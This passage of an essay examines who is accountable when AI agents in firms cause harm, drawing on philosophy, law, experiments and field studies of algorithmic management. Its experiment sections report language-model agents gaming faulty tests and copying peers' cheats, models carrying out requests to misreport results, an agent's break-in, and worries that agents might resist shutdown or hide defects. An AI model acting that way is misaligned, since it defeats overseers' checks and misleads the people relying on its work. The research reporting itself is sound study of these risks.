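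### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, had already proposed a standard for avoiding such gaps. Its tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Its tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for what it does. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Tracking is a requirement on the machine, whereas Himmelreich's requirements apply mainly to the commander, who must be able to bring about or prevent the risk.

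Both conditions apply to each of the four powers. At Northmoor they would require roughly the following:

| Power | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | The objective gives solving a problem priority over closing a ticket when the two conflict | Dunne understands what her targets will encourage and accepts that she must answer for them |
| Controlling the memory | The agent can see that a customer has already reported the same fault | Somebody keeps the records long enough to find out who changed what, and knows why that matters |
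| Changing the reward function | The score falls when a customer gives up | Somebody understands the combined effect of Wolski's formula and Larkfield's own scoring |
| Stopping the system | The agent hands tickets to staff when there are signs that it is not helping | Somebody can both recognise a failure and order a halt |

Northmoor fails most of these tests. It fails the tracing test because Dunne has the formal authority, Wolski has the knowledge, and neither can see Larkfield's scoring.

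The account leaves open whose reasons should count in tracking. Northmoor's shareholders and customers, for example, may disagree about when a ticket is worth closing. It also leaves open how much a person must understand for tracing to succeed. Nobody can follow every weight in a large model, so tracing must require something less, such as knowing what the score encourages and how the system tends to fail.

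### The moral crumple zone

Firms can appear to satisfy the tracing condition by putting a person next to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

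One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. They did make mistakes, but public discussion focused on those mistakes more than on a system that did the routine flying and handed over control in an emergency. Elish also discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-panel light misled the operators about a valve. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

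Suppose Northmoor responds to complaints by hiring a reviewer who must approve every closure. She handles 480 in an eight-hour shift, or one a minute, and sees only the agent's summary. Her name is on every bad closure, although she did not choose the target, the formula or her workload. By contrast, a reviewer who had the time and information to spot a stalled customer, but approved the closure anyway, would deserve some of the blame. To decide whether the reviewer is in a crumple zone, the board has to compare the blame she receives with the control she had.

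### Committees, vetoes and degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure one part of shared responsibility. Under the ordinary test of causation, a person's act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when more people contributed than the outcome required. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to say the votes did not cause the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became decisive.

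A choice's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change to make it decisive. If the choice was not a cause, the degree is 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

The same calculation works for a firm that is deciding whether to release a system, or whether to stop one:

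| Arrangement | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Five members vote 5–0 for release | 2 | 1/3 each |
| Five members vote 3–2 for release | 0 | 1 for each vote in favour, 0 for each vote against |
| Three officers each hold a veto on release, and all approve | 0 | 1 each |
| Any one of three officers can stop a harmful system, and none does | 0 | 1 each |
| Two of three officers must agree to stop it, and none acts | 1 | 1/2 each |

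In the 5–0 vote, one member's vote could reverse the result only if two other members also voted against release. With vetoes, any officer could have blocked the release alone. The three officers' degrees of responsibility add up to 3, so the degrees are not shares of a fixed total. A firm can therefore give a fourth officer a veto without reducing anyone else's responsibility, whereas adding members to a committee does reduce it when the vote is unanimous. Requiring two signatures for an emergency stop similarly reduces responsibility for failing to stop.

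Vetoes also have drawbacks. Chockler and Halpern observe that the measure also describes fault tolerance, because if a component has a degree of 1, its failure alone changes the outcome. An officer who can block a harmful release can also block a useful one by mistake, whereas a committee protects the firm against one member's bad judgement. Vetoes make more sense where a wrongful refusal does much less harm than a wrongful release.

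Halpern himself calls the definition "naive" in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). For example, if one voter controls 1,000 votes and can split them, and another controls a single vote, the second still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 when both back the winner. He mentions several alternatives, such as 1/2ᵏ, which would lower each member's degree in the 5–0 vote from 1/3 to 1/4. Some experiments suggest that people judge responsibility roughly in line with the definition, though they also seem to consider how many different changes would make a choice decisive.

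The answer also depends on what the investigator includes in the causal model. In Halpern's example of a forest fire, oxygen cannot count as a cause if the investigator treats it as background. If Northmoor's investigators treat the three-day closing rule as a fixed fact about the software, whoever chose it will not appear among the causes.

Even with a good model, the measure does not determine who deserves blame. The overworked reviewer has a degree of responsibility of 1 for each bad closure, because her refusal would have prevented it. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. They account for knowledge in a separate "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, averaged over the situations he or she considered possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but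 nobody knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose Wolski thought there was a 20% chance that his formula would cause stalling. If it did, his responsibility would be 1, so his degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the board decides that he should have worked through the formula, and that he would then have put the chance at 90%, his degree of blame on that basis is 0.9. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have used both what a person believed and what the person should have believed. Halpern adds that companies sometimes delete emails to hide what they knew, which is one reason the person who controls the records should not be the only one under investigation. This version of blame still leaves out intentions and alternatives, so it would treat Wolski the same whether he was trying to help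 customers or to earn a bonus.

### Could an AI agent answer for itself?

A more radical proposal is to make the AI agent itself answerable. According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, most legal systems impose liability only on a legal person, such as a human or a company, and AI agents do not have that status. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that the law could change this without deciding whether AI is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote.

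Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Maritime law has long dealt with absent owners by letting a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim. They suggest that agents could similarly be required to register and hold capital or insurance. They compare this to the *peculium*, a fund that Roman slave owners gave slaves to trade with, which also capped the owner's liability. The case for treating the agent as a person is weaker at Northmoor, where customers know which company deployed it. But Leibo and colleagues argue that even a known owner may escape liability by claiming that the agent's decision was unforeseeable.

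In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law also needs to influence agents directly, because people cannot supervise everything they do. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals. Their proposed "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run, is meant to provide both. It has a digital certificate for every official action, it can own property, and people can sue it. Its owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to avoid conduct that would lead to damages, even if they have no regard for the law itself.

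DeBardeleben objects that the consequences of an AI system's action fall on people and institutions, not on the component that selects the action. A system may predict a penalty and still choose a harmful action if its deployment rewards finishing the task. He accepts that future systems might have a lasting interest in their own operation, but warns that such systems could resist shutdown or hide their defects. Leibo and colleagues raise the further difficulty that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials.

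Whether a sanction could work depends on how the agent operates. A court's fine would change the behaviour of Northmoor's agent only if its account balance affected its reward, instructions or plans. Wolski or Larkfield would have to arrange that, so the fine would depend on the people who can already change the reward. Because the agent is retrained weekly, the version that pays the fine might also not be the version that stalled the customers. Arbel and colleagues' argument is more plausible for a long-running agent that manages its own resources, because a loss would interfere with what it is trying to do.

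A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) fears that personhood would allow "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for what they chose to let it do. The risk depends on whether the agent would be liable as well as its owner or instead of its owner. Assets and insurance can compensate victims even if they never deter the software, and an insurer would have reason to examine the reward function before offering cover. But if Northmoor's agent held £1 million and caused £3 million of losses, a cap like the *peculium*'s would leave customers £2 million short.

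## Experiments on delegation, blame and human oversight

Philosophers disagree about who deserves blame when a machine causes harm. Experiments can test the related factual questions of whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them and whether others then punish them less. Most of these experiments use small sums of money or invented companies. This makes it easier to isolate a cause, but harder to know how much that cause matters in a real firm, where people have colleagues, careers and auditors.

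### Asking a machine to cheat

A person who gives a machine a broad goal can profit from its cheating without having asked for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people use this opportunity. Participants recruited online in the United States all saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

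Köbis and colleagues assigned 597 people at random to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report for them. Of these three, one group wrote a rule for each of the six numbers. Another chose one of three sets of training data. The reports were honest in the first set, sometimes inflated in the second and always six in the third. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 people, those in the three delegation groups could instead report the rolls themselves, and about half did. The results among those who delegated were almost the same as in the first study.

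| What the participant did | Share who were honest | Share if people chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll | about 95% | almost 0% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% | almost 0% |
| Chose training data | about 50% | 33% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to moral cost. Someone who writes a rule that turns a 1 into a 6 has to recognise it as a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. They had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, because writing a rule to misreport seemed no easier than misreporting directly.

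The figure for the dial is harder to interpret because only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have produced almost the same result. The participants had money at stake and probably did not choose at random, but some may have seen a middle position as a reasonable compromise. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in the size of the reported rolls, though random choices would have raised those too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that broad goals increase cheating than it is of the size of the increase.

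Language models take instructions in ordinary language, as employees do. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a model. By the writers' own classification, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate for explicit rules. Independent human raters put the share at 40%. The study found no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to.

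Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them to comply. These people carried out roughly 40% of the requests to cheat fully, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

The fourth study used tax reporting instead of dice. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, 61% of model agents and 26% of human agents complied, while 35% of each group declared everything. Most of the difference came from the 39% of human agents who declared part of the income, compared with 4% of model agents. A firm that replaces its staff with software may therefore lose people who would have carried out a dishonest order only partly.

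Warnings reduced the models' compliance, but their wording and position mattered. In the die-roll task, a general reminder about fairness and integrity made GPT-4 mostly honest, but the three newer models still mostly cheated. The most effective warning was "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", placed at the end of the user's own message. A firm can write such a specific warning only if someone has already thought of the misconduct, and contracts and reward functions are incomplete for the same reason. The exact percentages are weak evidence of how models released since then behave.

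### Why vague goals matter

An executive who sets an objective is in much the same position as the people with the dial. Dunne asked for solved problems at lower cost and left it to Wolski's formula and Larkfield's training to find a method. If the method is dishonest, she can truthfully say she never asked for it. Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that such vagueness is not always innocent, since it may appeal to people who would not write the dishonest instruction themselves. This supports Kerr's suspicion that some managers get exactly the behaviour they wanted.

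A board cannot tell from a vague objective alone whether the executive was unaware of how the system would meet it or preferred not to know. It can ask her to state before launch what should happen when two aims conflict. That would make her instructions less like the dial and more like the written rules. About a quarter of the people who wrote rules still cheated, but a dishonest rule leaves a record that a board can use. Köbis and colleagues similarly recommend avoiding interfaces that let people easily claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

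They also suggest keeping an option not to delegate, because 74% of participants in each of the last two studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Employees often do not have that choice.

The experiments leave out several features of a firm. Participants in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, kept the gain themselves, and did not have to justify it to a superior. An executive's bonus may tempt her much more, but the prospect of an audit may deter her. The experiments also did not test divided control. Each participant controlled the whole instruction, whereas Dunne and Wolski each control part of it, so each can regard the dishonest part as the other's work.

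### Blame for the person who delegates

People would have a further reason to delegate if others blamed them less when a machine failed. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested this with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another person's payment. The agent was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The algorithm made errors as often as the people in the room. The person affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and stated in advance what they would do after a success or a failure, with and without delegation.

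Success earned similar rewards in every case. Failure also earned a small reward on average, so "punishment" mostly means a smaller bonus. In the group with human agents, people whose own work failed received €0.73 and people whose agent failed received €0.83. In the group with the algorithm, the figures were €0.85 and €1.30. Only the gap in the algorithm group, about 44 cents, was statistically significant.

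Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines may help people avoid punishment. They tested the gap within each group but did not report a test of whether the two gaps differed. A rough calculation from their averages and p-values suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a machine protects its user better than a human delegate would.

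The participants did not appear to exploit any such protection. When the agent was an algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person. This difference was not significant either. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. The failures were honest mistakes, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge an executive who set a harmful target.

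### Outrage at the firm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of how people react to biased hiring. In one, 804 people read about AeonTech, an invented company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had rated women lower. Outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this accounted statistically for the gap. The first 240 participants had not shown a significant difference, so the researchers registered a larger sample and continued.

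The evidence is weaker for outrage at the company. In a study of 482 people, Bigman and colleagues measured it before and after participants learned of the discrimination:

| Who screened applicants | Outrage before | Outrage after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 24 | 65 | 41 |
| Human specialist | 11 | 60 | 49 |

The discrimination increased outrage at AeonTech less when an algorithm was involved, but people already disliked the company's use of an algorithm, so the final difference in outrage, about four points, was not significant. In another study, participants compared two companies side by side and rated how much blame, punishment and anger each deserved. The company with the biased algorithm scored slightly lower (54) than the one with the biased specialist (60). When the screening improved equality, however, the company with the algorithm received less praise. In the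 last of the eight studies, people were less likely to find a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

Bigman and colleagues also varied what people knew about the programmers. Participants who read that the algorithm came from a firm hostile to women were as outraged by its discrimination as by a human's. Those who read that the firm treated women equally were much less outraged. This suggests that any protection a firm gets from its algorithm may disappear when an investigation reveals bad conduct by the people who built it.

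Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the gap in outrage was larger for those who said they knew more about AI. Bigman and colleagues did not find out why. If the same is true elsewhere, a firm that relies on its engineers to report a biased algorithm may be relying on the people who are least disturbed by it.

Other experiments contradict the idea that algorithms seem less prejudiced than humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the conflicting results.

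Experiments published in 2025 also give organisations less reason to expect leniency. Citizens held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff, though they assigned more responsibility to bodies that had developed the algorithm themselves than to those that had used an outside supplier's. That difference would matter to a firm like Northmoor, which buys its model from a vendor. In a separate experiment, participants judged people who acted selfishly on an AI system's advice to be more responsible than those who did so on human advice, but punished both groups equally.

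The evidence does not support a general rule that firms escape blame by using algorithms. Almost all of it comes from people who read a short scenario about strangers. A board or a court has more information, more time and the power to ask questions, and an employee who lost a promotion has more reason to be angry.

### Do overseers correct a biased system?

A common safeguard is to have a person review an AI system's recommendations, and EU law requires human oversight for some systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how well this works in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

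First, 528 members of the public took part as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. One group had no AI, one had the fair model and one had the generic model. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned users of the generic one that it could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so a participant could see that the model lowered an applicant's grade for being a woman.

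The warning and the explanations did not make people more sceptical of the generic model, whose recommendations they followed about as often as the fair model's. Without AI, the professionals had slightly favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. With the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

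The overseers did not simply obey the software. When one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. Oversight therefore changed many individual decisions without removing the bias. In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) says that oversight "may even perpetuate" discrimination. The experiment had no group in which the model decided alone, so it cannot show how much better or worse the outcomes would have been without the overseers.

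The pay scheme may also have discouraged corrections. Participants earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, but nothing for treating applicants equally. Most would have earned more by following either model completely. Many employers similarly judge recruiters by how well their hires perform. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 participants and found that these participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The interviewees also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

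In the experiment, recruiters had only six facts and a grade, and a mistake had little effect on their careers. At work, they can interview applicants, ask colleagues and look at a fuller record. The experiment still shows that a firm cannot assume a professional will correct a bias just because the software discloses it.

Gaudeul and colleagues did not measure blame, so their experiment cannot show whether oversight shifted it to the reviewer. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone implies that it would. Feier and colleagues cite experiments with the opposite result, in which people who monitored an AI system received less blame for wrongdoing than people who worked without one. A firm that wants to know whether its reviewers prevent harm should look at how outcomes change when they intervene. Counting approvals and rejections is a poor substitute, because the professionals rejected many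 decisions and still discriminated.

### Conduct that no one instructed

One agent in the Hugging Face break-in justified its attack partly by citing what its peers were doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, that tested whether agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent was a separate session of a language model, and about 80% used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna.

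The agents had to write code for problems in which one faulty test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code to suit a particular test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. In some experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label for each submission.

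The following results all come from gpt-5.6-luna, in several different experiments:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, with a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the tests | 44% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
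| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Imitation explains at most part of the rise from 7% to 94%, because one sentence about acceptance led 44% of lone agents to cheat. A better comparison changes only the number of accepted cheats in the record. When Vaid raised that number from zero to one, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

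Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. One likely reason is the label, which suggests that the system permits the method. Another is that the record still shows agents the working code after a cheat is rejected. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

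Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% in the three rounds after it first appeared. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. However, when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

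The habit seems to last mainly when agents keep the conversation in memory. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty team record. Of these, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Clearing the conversation therefore removed most of the effect. Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats entered a lasting memory or a training set.

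All of these agents had instructions not to cheat, but people made the decisions that allowed the cheating to spread. They wrote the faulty test, let it determine acceptance, gave the agents a shared record and chose the model. They could not have predicted which agent would cheat, but by Himmelreich's standard they still controlled the risk that agents would copy one another. Since Vaid published these results, it is also harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the copying.

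Suppose Larkfield runs many copies of Northmoor's agent and lets them read one another's closed tickets. One copy stalls a customer until the ticket closes, and Northmoor's software marks the ticket as solved. If the other copies imitate this tactic, Wolski is accountable for the rule that marked the ticket as solved, and Larkfield is accountable for the shared record. Dunne is accountable for whether anybody had the job of checking solved tickets and the power to reverse them. If nobody at Northmoor has that job, Dunne cannot blame the agents for failing to correct one another. Vaid recommends hidden tests before accepting any work, and a way to reverse an acceptance afterwards.

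This would probably happen less often in ordinary work than it did in the experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with no honest solution, whereas most customers' problems have one. The closest equivalent at Northmoor would be an agent that cannot repair a fault but has a target that still requires it to close the ticket.

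## Field studies and surveys: who holds the powers in practice

Experiments rarely show who sets the targets in a working company or who can change them. The longest record of who holds these powers comes from algorithmic management, in which software does some or all of what managers did, such as assigning work and monitoring, paying and dismissing workers. Much of this software is simpler than an adaptive system, and some only counts tasks and compares the count with a target. But somebody still has to choose the target, keep the records, write the formula and decide when to overrule the software.

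The term dates from 2015, when Min Kyung Lee and colleagues studied drivers for Uber and Lyft, whose apps assigned rides, raised fares when demand was high and used passengers' ratings to evaluate drivers. In 2020, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin drew on research from many kinds of workplace to describe how employers used algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) mentions shops that use software to plan shifts around customer demand, call centres that use it to correct an employee's tone of voice during a call, and warehouses that use it to measure how fast people work.

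### Four studies of workers under algorithmic management

Cheon and Erickson studied Amazon's warehouses in the United States. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (Meng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 couriers and 23 customers of food delivery platforms in China. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026), researchers at IIT Madras in India spoke to 16 gig workers, who drive, deliver or provide home services through an app, and to 21 other people with a stake in the industry. *Constructing Algorithmic Authority* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Chinese agencies that train and manage livestreamers. The researchers did nine months of fieldwork and interviewed 44 streamers, former streamers and agency staff.

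| Setting | Who set the targets | Who could explain or override a decision | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon warehouses | The company | Local managers could excuse a recorded pause or edit the record | The worker, unless a manager accepted the explanation |
| Chinese food delivery | The platform, through its estimated arrival times | Couriers explained delays to customers but could not correct what the app showed | The courier |
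| Indian gig work | The platform | Chat support, which struggled with penalties, deactivated accounts and missing pay | The worker, even for delays due to traffic |
| Chinese live-streaming | The video platform, through its recommendations, and the agency, through its rankings | Agency staff offered explanations but did not control the algorithm | The streamer |

These studies rely on small samples of people who agreed to talk. Workers who join an online community to discuss their job may have more complaints than those who don't. Many warehouse workers whom Cheon approached refused because they had signed a confidentiality agreement or feared she worked for Amazon. The studies are better evidence of how control works in these places than of how many workers have the same experience.

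### What a warehouse manager can change

Amazon's warehouse workers have a target for the number of items they handle in an hour, which they call "rate". Those who fetch items from the shelves reported a target of just over 200 when they started and 420 in peak season. Workers scan a barcode at each step, so the system can time the gaps between scans. After a few minutes without a scan, it records "time off task", and the worker may have to explain the gap to a manager. One worker said that more than two hours of unexplained time meant instant dismissal.

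The manager then decides whether to believe the explanation. Some workers said managers cleared a gap when the equipment was at fault, but others described warnings for things they could not have prevented. One said a stopped conveyor belt counted against the people working on it. When the system wrongly recorded an hour's break for another worker, the managers believed the worker's account. That worker had a good relationship with them and thought colleagues on worse terms might have had trouble.

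Managers can also edit the record themselves. Scanners do not register some kinds of work, such as restocking a station or training a colleague, so somebody has to enter it by hand. One worker said that managers used the same editing function to hide hours that made them look bad. A team's throughput is the number of items it handles divided by its hours. If a team handles 18,000 items in 100 hours, its throughput is 180 an hour. If the manager then moves ten of those hours into a category that does not count, throughput rises to 200 an hour for the same 18,000 items.

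Local managers therefore had some control over the memory. The company set the rate, and the discretion that workers described managers having was over excuses and corrections. Cheon and Erickson interviewed no managers, so the study cannot show whether any manager argued with head office about the rate. It does suggest that head office would have trouble judging whether the rate is reasonable, because the figures it would consult include local managers' edits.

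Workers also change the figures. One printed the barcodes for several shelves and items and scanned them all while standing still. Another scanned one book ten times, then put ten identical books on the shelf together. Some logged out for five minutes when the system gave them a route with long walks between items, so that it would reassign the route. Cheon and Erickson think Amazon is unlikely to stop such tricks, because they mostly serve its interest in high productivity. This is plausible for the books, which reach the shelf sooner, but less so for the unwanted route, because a colleague still has to walk it and only the distribution of scores changes.

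### Explanations from people who cannot change the rule

Under algorithmic management, the person who has to explain a decision often did not make it and may not know the reason for it.

The live-streaming agencies are the clearest case. Xiao and colleagues spoke to both staff and streamers, so they could compare what managers believed with what they told streamers. Among themselves, managers treated the video platform's algorithm as volatile and planned around probabilities, but they told streamers it was transparent, fair and responsive to effort. The agencies built this version into their training materials and performance rankings. Most streamers receive no basic salary and live on viewers' gifts, so an evening when the platform recommends them to few people can cost them their income. A streamer who believes the algorithm rewards effort will blame such an evening on not trying hard enough.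 Many streamers responded by working on their skills and routines or buying better equipment.

An agency might defend the simpler story because "the algorithm is unpredictable" gives a beginner nothing to work on. But the story also benefits the agency, which can blame a bad result on the streamer rather than on its own advice. Some streamers began to doubt the story when they did not get the promised results, and some left their agency or the industry.

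Indian gig workers received most decisions through an app, but they believed that human teams controlled the rules behind it. Kumar and Narayanan contrast this belief with the algorithm's actual role in allocating work and judging performance. The workers were partly right, because somebody at the company decided what the algorithm should favour and how large a penalty should be. But they had difficulty reaching that person. Chat support was the feature they used most, but it handled penalties, deactivated accounts and pay disputes poorly.

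The workers wanted a human to take over such cases within a fixed time, and the EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers a right to human review of certain decisions. A reviewer needs the authority to reverse a penalty and enough information to see that it was wrong. Without both, the reviewer can only repeat the chatbot's answer. Even a reviewer with both works on one case at a time. Some of Kumar and Narayanan's other interviewees described warehouse targets that took no account of floods or extreme heat. Excusing each late worker afterwards would be slow and uneven, whereas someone who controls the target could lower it for everyone that morning.

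### Blame for the person on the map

A customer waiting for food sees a dot on a map, an estimated arrival time and stages such as "meal picked up". Meng and colleagues found that customers treated these as direct evidence of how the courier was behaving. They took a dot that did not move as a sign of laziness, and a bend in the route as a detour to deliver somebody else's order. One customer asked what the point of an arrival time was if the courier did not have to keep to it. Customers could not see when the restaurant was late or the platform had combined several orders. One criticised a courier and later found out that the courier had been passing through an area with a poor mobile signal.

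Couriers are held responsible for arrival times that the platform calculates. According to earlier research that Meng and colleagues cite, a platform can respond to a complaint by assuming the courier was at fault and imposing a financial penalty. One courier said of errors in the tracking data, "in the end I am the one who bears it". Another said customers contacted him whatever had gone wrong, because he was the easiest person to reach. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the blame comes from customers who cannot examine the system. Meng and colleagues attribute this blame to the app's design but do not claim that the designers intended it.

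Couriers responded by managing how they appeared on the customer's map. One knew faster shortcuts but avoided those with no signal, because he would disappear from the map. Others moved a little while waiting for an order so that their dot would not stand still. Staying visible and moving on the map had become a second target alongside delivery time, and meeting it could make the food arrive later.

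Customers are sometimes right to blame couriers for late orders. One courier admitted that some colleagues take on too many orders and so follow winding routes. Meng and colleagues did not compare the interviews with delivery records, so they cannot say how many accusations were fair. Another courier wanted the app to record when couriers arrive at and leave each restaurant. For example, if an order came 40 minutes late and the record showed a 25-minute wait at the restaurant, the courier's riding could explain at most 15 minutes of the delay. Couriers cannot create this evidence alone, because the platform decides what the app records and who can see it.

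### What managers report

The managers who use such software have a more favourable view of it. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, present a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Mid-level managers answered for their firms. The survey covered 15 uses of software, such as allocating shifts, tracking the speed of work and sanctioning poor performance. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* gives the following adoption rates:

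| Share of firms with at least one tool to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Do any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

The figures are high partly because the definition is broad. A program that records working hours counts, even if it uses no AI and a person makes every decision. Adoption was lower for tools with more serious consequences for workers. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had a tool to sanction poor performance and 23% had one to reward good performance.

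Among managers who used the software, 60% thought it had improved their decisions. They said it gave them more information, speed and autonomy. Nobody checked whether the decisions had improved, and the workers affected might have disagreed. The greater autonomy is compatible with what the warehouse workers described, since a manager with detailed records has more to decide about each employee, even if somebody else sets the rate.

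Nearly two-thirds of these managers had noticed at least one problem with the software they used at work. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision turned out to be wrong, which 28% reported. In addition, 27% said they could not follow the software's logic, and 27% saw inadequate protection of workers' health. The managers' uncertainty about accountability is notable because an employee would probably complain to them first.

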